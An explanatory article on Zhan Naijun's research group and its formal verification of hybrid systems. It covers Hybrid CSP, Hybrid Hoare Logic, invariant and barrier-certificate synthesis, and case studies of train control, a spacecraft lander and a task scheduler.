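# Zhan Naijun's group and the formal verification of hybrid systems and learned controllers

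## The group, its modelling language and the first Hybrid Hoare Logic (2010–2013)

Zhan Naijun is a Chinese computer scientist who works on formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. He built a group at the Institute of Software, Chinese Academy of Sciences (ISCAS) in Beijing, and is now a professor at Peking University. The group studies systems in which software controls a physical process, such as high-speed trains, spacecraft landing on the Moon or Mars, and cruise control in cars. Its members write one mathematical model of the software and the physics, then try to prove that no run of the model reaches a dangerous state.

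Engineers usually look for dangerous states by testing and simulation. Each test starts the system in one state and follows it for a limited time. But a train's speed can take any value in a range, so there are infinitely many starting states, and testing leaves nearly all of them untried. A proof can cover the whole range, but it applies only to the model, so a train proved safe may still overrun if the model's equations for the brakes are wrong.

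### Hybrid systems, invariants and Hoare triples

A room with a thermostat is a hybrid system because its state changes both continuously, according to differential equations, and in discrete steps, controlled by a program. Let x be the room's temperature in degrees and ẋ its rate of change per minute. With the heater on, ẋ = 0.1(30 − x), and with it off, ẋ = 0.1(10 − x). The program switches the heater off at 22 degrees and on at 18. A safety requirement specifies a region that the system must never leave, such as 15 to 25 degrees. The 2013 tutorial *Formal Modelling, Analysis and Verification of Hybrid Systems*, by Zhan, Wang and Zhao, defines a system as safe if every state it can reach lies in that region.

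For most classes of hybrid system, no algorithm can compute all the reachable states exactly, so the group usually looks for an invariant, a condition that, once true, stays true however the system evolves. For the thermostat, 18 ≤ x ≤ 22 is an invariant. At 18 degrees the heater comes on and the temperature rises by 1.2 degrees a minute; at 22 the heater goes off and the temperature falls at the same rate, so it stays within the range. Proving this requires only the sign of ẋ at the two limits, not a solution of the equations.

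Zhan and colleagues call this an *inductive* invariant, and use "invariant" alone for any condition that holds in all reachable states. For example, "x is not 23" is an invariant of our thermostat when it starts at 20 degrees, because it holds in every state reached from there. But it is not inductive, because a room that started at 24 with the heater off would satisfy it and then cool through 23. A proof therefore cannot rely on this condition alone.

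The other ingredient is the Hoare triple, named after Tony Hoare. The triple {P} c {Q} means that if P holds before program c runs, and c terminates, then Q holds afterwards. This is enough for a program that sorts a list, but in a physical process, what happens along the way matters too. If x is the room temperature, a faulty thermostat that let the room reach 40 degrees and brought it back to 20 before stopping would satisfy {18 ≤ x ≤ 22} thermostat {18 ≤ x ≤ 22}. A Hoare logic for hybrid systems therefore also has to cover the time between start and end.

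### Zhan Naijun, his co-workers and their funding

Zhan studied mathematics and then computer science at Nanjing University. According to an older curriculum vitae in X-MOL's directory entry *詹乃军*, he received his doctorate from ISCAS in 2000, worked at the University of Mannheim from May 2001 to July 2004, and returned to ISCAS that September, where he became a full research professor in 2008. He is now Boya Distinguished Professor at Peking University, according to MEMOCODE 2025's *Keynote Speakers*. He moved there in 2023 or 2024. Central South University's *中科院软件所詹乃军研究员学术报告通知* (2023), a February 2023 talk notice, lists him at ISCAS, while the 2024 revision of *A Generalized Hybrid Hoare Logic* (Zhan, Jin and colleagues, 2023) lists Peking University first and ISCAS second.

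The same revision shows where several of his main co-workers were working by 2024. Wang Shuling, who has worked on the logic since at least 2012, and Jin Xiangyu were at ISCAS, and Bohua Zhan had moved to Huawei. Chen Mingshuai received his doctorate from ISCAS in 2019, spent three years at RWTH Aachen and joined Zhejiang University in early 2023, according to the Institute of Software, Chinese Academy of Sciences' *老问题的新方法*. Xue Bai has written with Zhan Naijun since 2017, mostly on computing which states a system can reach. Collaboration has continued since the moves, and dblp's bibliography *Naijun Zhan* lists papers from 2026 with both Wang Shuling and Bohua Zhan.

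Peking University's *詹乃军*, his faculty page, lists four current projects worth 38.6 million yuan in all.

| Project | Funder | Period | Million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical methods for verifying safety-critical software frameworks | Ministry of Science and Technology | Nov 2022 – Oct 2027 | 14.9 |
| Modelling and building reusable software components for embedded systems (Zhan leads one part) | National Natural Science Foundation | Jan 2022 – Dec 2026 | 3.2 |
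| Formal verification of the Dongfeng microkernel operating system | Fourth Academy, China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation | Oct 2021 – Dec 2023 | 17.5 |
| International outstanding team | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Jan 2024 – Dec 2026 | 3.0 |

The largest sum came from a defence manufacturer, for a project whose end date has passed. The project concerns verifying a microkernel, the small core of an operating system on which everything else runs, so it is program verification rather than work on hybrid systems. X-MOL also lists national projects on spacecraft software that began in 2012 and 2015, so space and defence money is not new to the group.

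### Hybrid CSP

Zhan and colleagues model hybrid systems in Hybrid CSP (HCSP), which adds differential equations to CSP, Hoare's language of processes that exchange messages. He Jifeng proposed the idea in 1994, and Zhou Chaochen, Wang Ji and Anders Ravn developed it into a language in 1995–96. Most researchers instead model hybrid systems as automata, with one differential equation for each discrete state. Zhan and colleagues argue in the tutorial that automata, like other state machines, give little support for structured description, which becomes a problem when a system has many interacting parts.

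The main constructs are these:

- `x := e` assigns the value of e to x and takes no time.
- `ch!e` sends the value of e along channel ch, and `ch?x` receives a value into x. Whichever side is ready first waits for the other.
- `⟨ẋ = f(x) & B⟩` lets x follow the differential equation as long as the condition B, its domain, holds. It ends when B becomes false.
- `⟨ẋ = f(x) & B⟩ ⊵ (ch!e → Q)` does the same, but a message on ch interrupts the evolution and the process goes on as Q. If B fails first, the process ends without the message.
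- `P ; Q` runs P and then Q, `B → P` runs P only if B is true, and `P*` repeats P a finite number of times.
- `P ‖ Q` runs both in parallel. They share no variables and can influence each other only by messages.

`wait d` is shorthand for a clock that starts at 0 and runs at rate 1 while it is below d. Here is the thermostat written as two processes, following the tutorial's plant and controller. The variable h is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off, and g is the controller's copy of h.

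```
Room       = ( (⟨ẋ = 0.1(10 + 20h − x) & true⟩ ⊵ (temp!x → skip)) ; heat?h )*
Controller = ( wait 1 ; temp?y ; (y ≥ 22 → g := 0) ; (y ≤ 18 → g := 1) ; heat!g )*
System     = Room ‖ Controller
```

The room warms or cools until the controller takes a reading, and then receives a new heater setting (`skip` does nothing). This model includes the delay between readings, which the first description left out. The controller reads the temperature only once a minute, so a room just below 22 degrees can heat up for another full minute, to 30 − 8e^(−0.1), or about 22.8. Similarly, it can cool to about 17.2. The old invariant therefore fails, and a proof has to use this wider band. The band is still inside the safe region, but with a slow enough controller the temperature could leave that region.

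### The logic of 2010

Liu, Lv and five colleagues, including Zhan and Zhou Chaochen, first extended Hoare's logic to this language in *A Calculus for Hybrid CSP* (2010). In the 2013 tutorial's revised form, an assertion of Hybrid Hoare Logic (HHL) has four parts, {Pre} P {Post; HF}: a precondition, a process, a postcondition, and a history formula that describes what happens between start and end. The history formula is written in the duration calculus, a logic of time intervals that Zhou had helped to invent. In it, ℓ = 5 means that the interval lasts five time units, ⌈S⌉ that S holds throughout the interval except perhaps at its right end, and HF₁ ⌢ HF₂ ("chop") that HF₁ holds on some first part of the interval and HF₂ on the rest.

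The rule for differential equations does the main work. Suppose someone supplies an invariant Inv of the equation, and the initial states satisfy it. Then Inv and the domain B hold throughout the evolution, and at the end Inv still holds while B has just failed. (The rule relaxes strict inequalities at the end point, so < becomes ≤.) For the heating phase, with Inv as 18 ≤ x ≤ 22 and B as x < 22, this gives

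{x = 18} ⟨ẋ = 0.1(30 − x) & x < 22⟩ {x = 22; ⌈18 ≤ x < 22⌉}

The postcondition follows because x is at most 22 by the invariant and at least 22 once B fails. A second rule adds a clock, so the history formula can also bound how long heating takes. Between 18 and 22 degrees the temperature rises by 0.8 to 1.2 degrees a minute, so heating takes between 3⅓ and 5 minutes. The faulty thermostat that overheats and recovers no longer passes verification.

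Reasoning about two communicating processes was harder. The rule for messages treats a communication as an assignment by the sender to the receiver's variable, after a wait in which the variables of whichever process is ready first stay constant. If the sender is ready after three time units and the receiver after five, the sender idles for two. The premise of the rule is an assertion about both processes up to that point. The controller and the room therefore cannot be verified separately and the results combined, because the rule that combines separate proofs applies only to processes that do not communicate. The loop rule also requires each round to take the same fixed time in both processes. Zhan and colleagues conceded in 2013 that the original logic could handle only closed systems, in which every partner is known in advance, which was a serious defect because the modelling language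 had been chosen for its modularity.

Wang, Zhan and Guelev (2012), in *An Assume/Guarantee Based Compositional Calculus for Hybrid CSP*, proposed a repair that proves each process under an assumption about its surroundings. It handled super-dense computation poorly. This is the convention that software takes no time compared with physics, so many steps can happen at one instant in a definite order. The thermostat's controller, for example, reads, compares and replies at the same moment. The duration calculus has trouble with this because it assigns one state to each point in time. If x := 1 is followed by x := 2, recording both gives ⌈x = 1⌉⁰ ⌢ ⌈x = 2⌉⁰, where the small zero marks a single instant. An axiom of the calculus turns this into "x = 1 and x = 2" at that instant, which is a contradiction. The tutorial's rule for sequences avoids the contradiction by deleting the first record, which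 keeps the logic consistent but loses the intermediate step.

Later versions of the logic took other approaches. Guelev, Wang and colleagues (2014) addressed the problem directly in *Super-dense computation in verification of hybrid CSP processes*. In *Compositional Hoare-style Reasoning about Hybrid CSP in the Duration Calculus*, Guelev, Wang and Zhan (2017) used a notion of time that can stand still while steps succeed one another. In *A Generalized Hybrid Hoare Logic*, Zhan and colleagues harshly criticise this whole line of the group's work. They call one remedy, giving each control step an infinitesimal running time, counter-intuitive. They also say that the duration calculus brought too much detail into proofs, especially inside a proof assistant, and that the approach lacked logical foundations, above all completeness. They replaced it with a logic based on traces, which are ordered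 records of messages and stretches of continuous evolution.

### The train control study

The first logic had one substantial industrial trial. Chinese high-speed trains run under the Chinese Train Control System at Level 3 (CTCS-3), with Level 2 as a backup. The specification describes 14 basic operating scenarios. In the tutorial, Zhan and colleagues asked what happens when a train has to change level and operating mode at the same place.

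A train may move only within its movement authority, a permission made up of track segments. Each segment has an end point, an operating mode and two speed limits; above the lower one the train must brake, and above the higher one it must brake at full force b. The train must also be able to slow down in time for the next segment. If it is at position s with speed v, the segment ends at e, and the next segment's higher limit is w, the condition is

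v² + 2bs < w² + 2be.

Rearranged, (v² − w²)/2b < e − s: the braking distance must be shorter than the track that remains.

In the scenario, a train runs under Level 2 in Full Supervision mode, with complete route information. At a point z it should switch to Level 3 and to Calling On mode, in which the equipment cannot confirm the route and the train must not exceed 40 km/h. The control centre initially sets the speed limits of a Calling On segment to zero. When a Level 3 train comes within 300 metres of such a segment, it prompts its driver to confirm, and if the driver does, the limits rise to 40 and 50 km/h.

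If the two changes happen at the same point, the rules block each other. The train can request the driver's confirmation only at Level 3, which it reaches only beyond z. But the speed limit beyond z stays at zero until the driver confirms, so the train stops and never gets through.

The specification requires the train to pass z eventually. Using HHL Prover, their implementation of the logic in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, the group proved that the modelled train never passes z, however long it runs. This property also suited the logic better than the original requirement, because it is a condition on every finite run and a Hoare-style assertion can express it. Zhan and colleagues concluded that the specification contained a design flaw.

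The theorem covers a narrower case than this conclusion. The modelled train already holds its movement authority and the control centre has already approved the change of level, so the model includes only the train and driver. The train starts more than 300 metres from z, at a "Level 2.5" that the group invented for the stretch on which both systems supervise it. The deadlock depends on how the group defined this level. It would disappear if a real train under joint supervision could already put the question to its driver, and a proof in Isabelle cannot establish what the railway's engineers meant by the text.

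The mechanisation was also incomplete, because the 2013 prover did not represent the equations of motion. It stored an invariant in their place, here the braking condition above, without checking that the invariant followed from the equations. For a train, this is easy to check by hand. Under full braking, v² + 2bs changes at the rate −2bv + 2bv = 0, so a train that satisfies the condition continues to satisfy it. The invariant for a lander cannot be checked in one line. The group already had a method for computing invariants but had not yet built it into the prover, so the user had to supply every one.

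## Finding invariants and barrier certificates (2011–2025)

In the train study, the group could find the invariant by hand. A safety proof needs no invariant if the equations of motion have a simple solution that can be substituted into the safety requirement, but most differential equations have no usable closed-form solution. Since 2011 Zhan's group has tried to automate the search for invariants, first with exact algebra and later with numerical optimization, which is much faster but introduces rounding errors.

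### Lie derivatives and the criterion of 2011

Suppose a set consists of all states where p ≥ 0, for some polynomial p. A solution that starts inside can only leave across the boundary p = 0, so whether it stays inside depends on which way solutions move there. The Lie derivative of p, written Lp, is the rate at which p changes along a solution. It equals the sum of each partial derivative of p times the rate of change of its variable, so computing it does not require solving the differential equations. Solutions move into the set at boundary points where Lp is positive and out of it where Lp is negative.

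Where Lp is zero, it does not settle the matter. Take the system ẋ = y, ẏ = 1 and the set x ≥ 0. Here p = x and Lp = y, which is zero at the boundary point (0, 0). Doing the same to Lp gives the second Lie derivative, L²p = 1. This is positive, so the solution from that point, x = t²/2, goes into the set. If ẏ were −1 instead, Lp would still be zero at (0, 0), but L²p would be −1 and the solution, x = −t²/2, would leave. (In the original system x ≥ 0 is not an invariant either, because Lp = −1 at (0, −1). It becomes one if the domain is y ≥ 0.)

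In general, the first Lie derivative that is not zero at a point decides the direction. If all of them are zero, the solution stays on the boundary. Earlier researchers had a criterion of this kind, but it required testing infinitely many derivatives. Liu, Zhan and Zhao (2011), in *Computing Semi-algebraic Invariants for Polynomial Dynamical Systems*, found a computable limit for systems whose equations are polynomial. They look for the first order i at which the next derivative is a combination of the earlier ones,

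Lⁱ⁺¹p = g₀p + g₁Lp + … + gᵢLⁱp,

where the g's are themselves polynomials. At any point where p and its first i derivatives are zero, the next one must then be zero too. Differentiating the equation shows the same for every later derivative, so nothing beyond order i can matter. Such an i always exists, by a theorem of Hilbert's about polynomials, and standard algebra software can find it. In the example above the derivatives are x, y, 1 and 0, so i = 2.

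The set p ≥ 0 is an invariant if and only if it contains the initial states and every solution that leaves it at a boundary point leaves the domain at the same moment. Liu and colleagues extended this criterion to all semi-algebraic sets, which are the sets described by polynomial inequalities combined with "and", "or" and "not". Some of these sets do not include all of their boundary, so the general criterion also involves following solutions backwards in time to check whether a solution outside the set has just come from inside.

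### Searching over templates

To find an invariant rather than check one, the user supplies a template, which is a polynomial with unknown coefficients. The computer then finds which coefficients satisfy the criterion at every state. It does this by quantifier elimination, which turns a statement about all x into an equivalent one that does not mention x. For example, "x² + bx + 1 ≥ 0 for all x" becomes "−2 ≤ b ≤ 2".

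Liu and colleagues tried this on an eight-variable system of two aircraft, each turning at a constant angular speed. If (d₁, d₂) is the velocity of one aircraft, the template u₁d₁² + u₂d₂² + u₀ = 0 gives an invariant when u₁ = u₂ and u₀ fits the starting speed. This invariant means that the aircraft's speed stays constant, as it should in a steady turn.

The method is complete relative to the template, meaning that it finds an invariant if any choice of coefficients gives one. The user still has to choose the template. A general polynomial of degree 6 in three variables already has 84 coefficients, and the computation needed for quantifier elimination grows doubly exponentially. In *Synthesizing Invariant Barrier Certificates via Difference-of-Convex Programming*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) reported that symbolic methods of this type could hardly handle any of their 24 benchmark systems,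 although 20 of them have only two or three variables.

### Barrier certificates

Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie had proposed an approach that needed less computation in 2004. It uses a barrier certificate, a function B that is at most zero on the initial states, is positive on the unsafe ones, and never goes from zero or below to positive along a solution. They ensured the last condition by requiring LB ≤ 0 everywhere, so that B never increases along a solution.

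A computer can search for such a B using sums of squares. A polynomial like x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1 cannot be negative, because it is a sum of squares. Any polynomial of even degree can be written as bᵀQb, where b is a list of monomials (here 1 and x) and Q is a symmetric matrix. It is a sum of squares exactly when some such Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀQz ≥ 0 for every vector z. Semidefinite programming (SDP) finds such matrices efficiently. A multiplier restricts a condition to part of the space. For instance, to prove that B ≤ 0 wherever I ≤ 0, one looks for a multiplier σ such that both σ and −B + σI are sums of squares. Where I ≤ 0, σI cannot be positive, so −B must be at least zero.

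However, the condition rejects many good certificates. Take the heating phase of the thermostat, ẋ = 0.1(30 − x), in which a room colder than 30 degrees never gets hotter than 30. The obvious certificate, B = x − 30, fails because LB = 0.1(30 − x) is positive while the room warms up. Kong, He and colleagues relaxed the condition to LB ≤ λB for a chosen negative λ in *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013). B may now increase while it is negative, but the limit on its rate of increase falls to zero as B approaches zero. The thermostat's certificate satisfies this condition with λ = −0.1.

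In *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013; journal version 2017), Dai, Gan, Xia and Zhan generalized this further by allowing LB ≤ ψ(B) for any function ψ such that a quantity obeying ẏ = ψ(y) cannot rise from below zero to above it. They also showed how to combine two functions into one certificate when neither would work alone. All these conditions are convex, meaning that any weighted average of two acceptable functions is also acceptable, which makes SDP applicable. The exact condition for an invariant is not convex, so every convex condition misses some certificates.

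Requiring only that LB ≤ 0 wherever B = 0 is unsound. If ẋ = 1 and B = x³, then LB = 3x² is zero at the boundary point x = 0, yet the solution crosses it. Wang and colleagues therefore brought back the higher derivatives. Their invariant barrier-certificate condition requires, for each order i up to the 2011 limit, that the i-th Lie derivative is at most zero wherever B and all earlier derivatives are zero. It rejects x³ because its third Lie derivative is 6. They proved that B satisfies the full condition exactly when B ≤ 0 is an inductive invariant that contains all initial states and no unsafe ones, so no weaker condition can guarantee an inductive invariant.

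### Solving the non-convex problem

The new condition is harder to solve. To show that LB ≤ 0 wherever B = 0, the solver needs a polynomial v such that −LB + vB is a sum of squares. Both B and v are unknown, so their coefficients get multiplied together. In the introductory example of Wang and colleagues, the system

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂,  ẋ₂ = x₁x₂ − 0.5x₂² + 0.1

starts in a disc of radius 1 around (0, 2) and must avoid x₂ ≤ −1. With B = ax₂ and v = s₀ + s₁x₁ + s₂x₂, this matrix must be positive semidefinite:

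```
[ −0.1a        0               0.5·a·s₀       ]
[  0           0               0.5·(a·s₁ − a) ]
[  0.5·a·s₀    0.5·(a·s₁ − a)  a·s₂ + 0.5a    ]
```

Because both a and the s's are unknown, this is a bilinear matrix inequality, which is NP-hard to solve in general. If either were fixed, it would be an ordinary SDP problem.

The method rewrites each product as a difference of two convex functions. For numbers, as = ¼(a + s)² − ¼(a − s)². For matrices, Wang and colleagues get a similar split by separating positive from negative eigenvalues. Only the subtracted part makes the constraint non-convex, so they replace it with its tangent at the current point. A convex function never lies below its tangent, so the replacement subtracts too little and makes the constraint stricter. Any solution of the new, convex problem therefore also solves the original. They solve it by SDP, take the tangent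 again at the solution, and repeat. Each round increases λ, the margin by which the constraints hold, and once λ reaches zero they have a candidate.

They start by setting every multiplier v to a constant. With only the first Lie derivative, this is the same search that Prajna and Jadbabaie or Kong and colleagues would run, so the method finds every certificate that the older ones find. In the example it stops after two rounds with a = −0.00363421. Since a is negative, B ≤ 0 means x₂ ≥ 0. It is easy to check by hand that solutions cross the line x₂ = 0 only upwards, because ẋ₂ = 0.1 there.

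The series of convex problems can get stuck at a local optimum. Branch and bound therefore cuts the range of template coefficients in half, tries again in each half, and continues until it finds a certificate or the pieces become too small. In the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues proved that the search succeeds if the pieces are small enough, the multipliers have high enough degree, and the template contains a certificate that still works after any small change to its coefficients. They call this weak completeness because of the last assumption, which the 2011 method does not need. The assumption excludes the aircraft invariant above, for instance, because u₁ and u₂ have to be exactly equal.

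For the benchmarks they ran the convex series without branch and bound, and compared it with two existing tools. PENLAB solves the same bilinear problems directly, and SOSTOOLS uses the condition of 2004. An exact check then sorted the certificates:

| Method | Valid | Invalid | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series of convex problems | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| PENLAB | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| SOSTOOLS | 11 | 10 | 3 |

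None of the 20 successes took longer than ten seconds, and in six of them the starting point was already valid. Only the new method solved the system "lie-high-order", which needs the second Lie derivative, so this example shows the value of the new condition itself. In the failure, "focus", the candidate was still invalid after 100 rounds. Branch and bound might have solved it, but the experiments don't show whether it would, so they provide little evidence about the algorithm that the completeness theorem describes. All 24 systems are purely continuous. Wang and colleagues expect no great difficulty in adding discrete switching, but did not test it.

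Completeness proofs for this kind of barrier certificate synthesis rely on Putinar's theorem, which says that a polynomial that is strictly positive on a bounded set can be represented using sums of squares. But positions and speeds in a model often have no bound. *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains* (2023), presented at a conference in 2024, handles these cases by homogenization, which adds a variable that rescales the states so that the whole infinite space fits onto part of a sphere, which is bounded.

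*Synthesizing Invariants for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2023, journal version 2025) deals with loops in ordinary programs. The conditions for a loop invariant involve no derivatives, only that one pass through the loop preserves the invariant, but the constraints are again non-convex. One of the paper's two algorithms approximates a whole region of valid coefficients from inside with increasing precision, and requires certificates that tolerate small changes. The other algorithm covers certain templates with equations, for which that requirement fails.

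### Rounded numbers and exact checks

SDP solvers calculate with rounded numbers, so their output may not be a valid proof. In the matrix above, the middle diagonal entry is zero. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on the diagonal must have zeros in that entire row, so s₁ has to be exactly 1. If the solver returns 0.9999999, the polynomial is no longer a sum of squares. *Pegasus* (2020), which describes an invariant generator for differential equations, also reports that certificates from such solvers are often numerically inaccurate.

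Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by using the solver only to propose a candidate B. They then discard the multipliers and test B itself against the definition, with quantifier elimination in Mathematica and with the solver Z3. In the example, s₁ does not matter once B is known, since x₂ ≥ 0 is an invariant regardless of how it was found. Testing B is much easier than finding it, because B no longer has unknown coefficients.

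This is a sound answer, but it limits how large the systems can be. The three undecided benchmarks have 7, 9 and 12 variables. For the largest, a quadcopter, the numerical search took 0.03 seconds, but neither tool could decide whether the result was valid. No system with more than four variables passed the exact check, which was the bottleneck here.

### The lander

The group's main practical example is a spacecraft in the last, slow phase of its descent. In the version that Zhan and colleagues used to test their trace-based logic, v is the vertical velocity in metres per second, with upwards positive, and w is the thrust divided by the mass:

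v̇ = w − 3.732,  ẇ = w²/2500.

The constant 3.732 is gravity. At constant thrust w still increases, because the craft burns fuel and gets lighter. Using w as a variable also removes the division by mass, which would have made the equations non-polynomial. Every 0.128 seconds the controller reads v and w and sets a new w:

f(v, w) = 3.732 − 0.01(w − 3.732) − 0.6(v + 1.5).

The craft's target velocity is −1.5 m/s, and its velocity v must stay between −1.55 and −1.45. It starts at v = −1.5 and w = 5670/1519, or about 3.73272. After 0.128 seconds, w has risen to 3.73343 and v to −1.49986. The controller then sets w to 3.732 − 0.01 × 0.00143 − 0.6 × 0.00014, or about 3.73190, just below gravitational acceleration. Repeating the calculation shows that v settles near −1.4994, well within the allowed range.

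To prove that the velocity never leaves the band, Zhan and colleagues look for a polynomial q(t, v, w), where t is the time since the last control step, such that q ≤ 0 is an invariant. It has to meet four conditions:

1. Wherever q = 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ 0.128, the Lie derivative of q is negative.
2. The starting state satisfies q(0, −1.5, 5670/1519) ≤ 0.
3. If q(0.128, v, w) ≤ 0, then q(0, v, f(v, w)) ≤ 0, so a control step preserves the invariant.
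4. If q ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ 0.128, then −1.55 < v < −1.45.

The first condition uses a strict inequality to avoid the higher derivatives, which makes it stronger than necessary but simpler to solve. The group's invariant generator found a suitable q, which proves that the descent is safe for any number of control steps. The theorem covers only a descent from one exact initial state and assumes that the controller measures v and w without error.

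Zhan and colleagues call this a lunar lander, which cannot be right. Gravity on the Moon is 1.62 m/s², so with w at 3.73 the craft would accelerate upwards at 2.1 m/s². That value of w is close to gravity on Mars, which is about 3.7 m/s².

The group verified a real lunar lander program in a 2014 study, which is also described in *Combining Formal and Informal Methods in the Design of Spacecrafts*. The study concerned China's first soft landing on the Moon, at the end of 2013, and engineers from the project helped choose the requirements. The model uses a gravity of 1.622 m/s² and a target velocity of −2 m/s, and the lander starts 30 metres up with a mass of 1,250 kg. The control period and the factors of 0.01 and 0.6 are the same, but a second fuel constant, 2800, applies when thrust exceeds 3,000 newtons. Using HHL Prover, the group proved that the velocity stays within 0.05 m/s of the target.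 They treated touchdown speed, engine shutdown and robustness to disturbances separately. An SDP solver found the invariant in two seconds, and the exact check took ten minutes.

The Martian numbers probably come from a later project, *Modeling and Verification of Descent Guidance Control of Mars Lander*, in which Bohua Zhan, Gu and colleagues (2021) applied the group's methods to the same phase of a Mars landing, descent guidance. The word "lunar" seems to have been left in when the constants changed, but this doesn't affect the theorem about the equations.

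## The trace-based logic and its provers (2022–2026)

The lander and its controller are two processes that exchange messages, and the first Hybrid Hoare Logic could not verify such processes separately. This limited HHL Prover to restricted forms of parallel programs (Mitsch, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2020, *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report*). In 2020 the group was already testing a logic based on traces, and Zhan and colleagues published its full theory in 2023.

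### Events and traces

A trace contains two kinds of event:

- **A message**, written ⟨ch!, v⟩ when the process sends the value v on channel ch and ⟨ch?, v⟩ when it receives v. Once sender and receiver have been matched, the event becomes ⟨ch, v⟩.
- **A stretch of evolution**, written ⟨d, p, rdy⟩. It lasts d time units, possibly forever. The trajectory p gives the state at each moment, and the ready set rdy lists the channel ends on which the process is waiting to communicate.

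The ready set is included because an HCSP message passes as soon as both sides are ready. One process therefore cannot spend time waiting to send on a channel while another waits to receive on it.

Take the sender `wait 1 ; ch!3` and the receiver `ch?x`, where s₁ and s₂ are their unchanging states while they wait:

```
wait 1 ; ch!3     ⟨1, s₁, ∅⟩  ⟨ch!, 3⟩
ch?x              ⟨1, s₂, {ch?}⟩  ⟨ch?, 3⟩
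both together     ⟨1, (s₁, s₂), ∅⟩  ⟨ch, 3⟩
```

The sender is not ready during the first time unit, so the receiver can wait for it and the traces fit together. (The printed example keeps ch? in the combined ready set, although the paper's rule removes shared channels.) If the sender is instead `ch!3`, one of its possible traces is ⟨1, s₁, {ch!}⟩ ⟨ch!, 3⟩, in which it waits one time unit for a partner. This trace does not fit the receiver's trace above because both processes would have been waiting on ch at the same time, so they can only communicate immediately.

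Traces also solve the problem with super-dense computation. Several messages can occur at the same instant, and the trace keeps their order. Assignments produce no event, so x := 1 followed by x := 2 no longer causes a contradiction.

### The rules for evolution and parallel processes

Assertions can now mention γ, the trace so far, so a triple needs no separate history formula. For a differential equation with domain B, the rule is

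```
{ (¬B → Q)  ∧  ∀d > 0. ( (∀t ∈ [0, d). B[p(t)/x]) ∧ ¬B[p(d)/x]
                          →  Q[p(d)/x, γ⌢⟨d, p, ∅⟩/γ] ) }
⟨ẋ = f(x) & B⟩
{ Q }
```

Here p is the solution that starts from the current state, Q[a/x] is Q with a in place of x, and ⌢ adds an event to the trace. If B is false at the start, nothing happens, so Q must already hold. Otherwise the evolution runs until the time d when B first fails, and Q must hold for the state p(d) and the extended trace. If the thermostat heats from 18 degrees and B is x < 22, the solution is p(t) = 30 − 12e^(−0.1t), which reaches 22 at d = 10 ln 1.5, or about 4.05 minutes. The trace then grows by one event of that length.

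When an equation has no usable solution, the user can supply an invariant instead and apply other rules. The trace then records only that some trajectory satisfied the invariant throughout. The strict barrier condition from the lander proof is one of these rules, and a more general one uses higher Lie derivatives.

The rule for sending a message covers three possibilities: the partner is ready at once, becomes ready after some wait, or never becomes ready. The rule for receiving also allows for every value that could arrive. Each process can therefore be verified without knowing its partner. If this gives {P₁} c₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} c₂ {Q₂}, the parallel rule combines them:

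```
{ P₁[ε/γ] ∧ P₂[ε/γ] }
c₁ ‖ c₂
{ ∃tr₁, tr₂. Q₁[tr₁/γ] ∧ Q₂[tr₂/γ] ∧ (tr₁ ‖ tr₂ ⇓ γ) }
```

Both processes start with the empty trace ε, and the last condition means that tr₁ and tr₂ synchronize to form γ. In the example, the receiver's own postcondition allows any value after any wait, but synchronization with the sender leaves only the value 3 after one time unit.

### Soundness, completeness and their limits

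Zhan and colleagues proved that the rules are sound, meaning that every triple they derive is true. They checked this proof in Isabelle/HOL.

The logic is incomplete, meaning that some valid triples have no proof. The triple {true} while B do S {false} is valid exactly when the loop never ends, and no proof system can prove every true statement of this kind. Validity is also undecidable, and no program can even list all the valid triples.

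Yet Zhan and colleagues also proved completeness *relative to* the first-order theory of differential equations. Given an oracle that could tell which statements of that theory are true, the rules would prove every valid triple. This is compatible with incompleteness because no algorithm can be such an oracle. The rules for messages, interrupts and parallel processes are therefore sufficient, and a proof of a valid triple fails only for lack of an invariant or a fact about arithmetic or differential equations.

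The difficulty in the proof is that this theory deals with real numbers, not traces, so the proof has to code each trace as a number. Two numbers can be stored in one by alternating their binary digits, so that 1.01 and 0.11 become 10.0111. A trajectory has infinitely many states, but it always follows one of the equations in the program, so its starting state, its duration and the index of that equation are enough to identify it.

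A second theorem gives completeness relative to the discrete fragment of the logic, which has no differential equations. Its proof replaces exact solutions with Euler approximations, which advance in small steps from x to x + h·f(x). An approximation may cross the boundary of B slightly too early or too late, so the translated statements include a margin of error that can be made as small as necessary. The discrete fragment is also undecidable, because its loops can be used to count.

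The Isabelle implementation includes a proof of soundness, while the completeness proofs are on paper. In one formula of the completeness proofs, the precondition of a loop uses "some" number of repetitions k where it should use "every" k, since the postcondition must hold however many times the loop runs. The error is easy to correct, and the theorem does not seem to depend on it.

### The scheduler

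The larger of the paper's two case studies is a scheduler for two tasks that share a processor. Each task has a priority, a period and a required running time. It waits for its period to end, sends the scheduler a request with its priority, and runs when it gets permission. If the new task has a higher priority than the running one, the scheduler stops the running task and starts the new one. Otherwise it adds the new task to a list and picks the highest-priority task from that list when the processor becomes free. A task still waiting when its period ends withdraws from the list.

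Many of these steps can happen at the same instant. For example, permission to run may arrive just as a task's period ends, and in the model the task can then either accept the permission or withdraw.

Zhan and colleagues proved that if both tasks start out waiting and the list is empty, every trace follows a pattern f, defined by cases. The pattern treats task 1 as more urgent. If task 1 is ready while task 2 is running, three messages follow with no time between them: task 1's request, an order to task 2 to stop, and permission for task 1 to run. The case in which both tasks run is defined as false, so it can never occur.

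The proof distinguishes 54 combinations of states and takes about 11,000 lines. The differential equations are only clocks, so almost all of the work is in handling the possible orders of events. The lander took 327 lines in the older prover, according to Mitsch and colleagues. Adding a third task would multiply the number of combinations, so it is doubtful that anyone could verify a realistic scheduler by hand this way.

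### Three provers

HHL Prover, which the group used for the scheduler, supports the full language. The user builds the proof interactively and Isabelle checks the steps.

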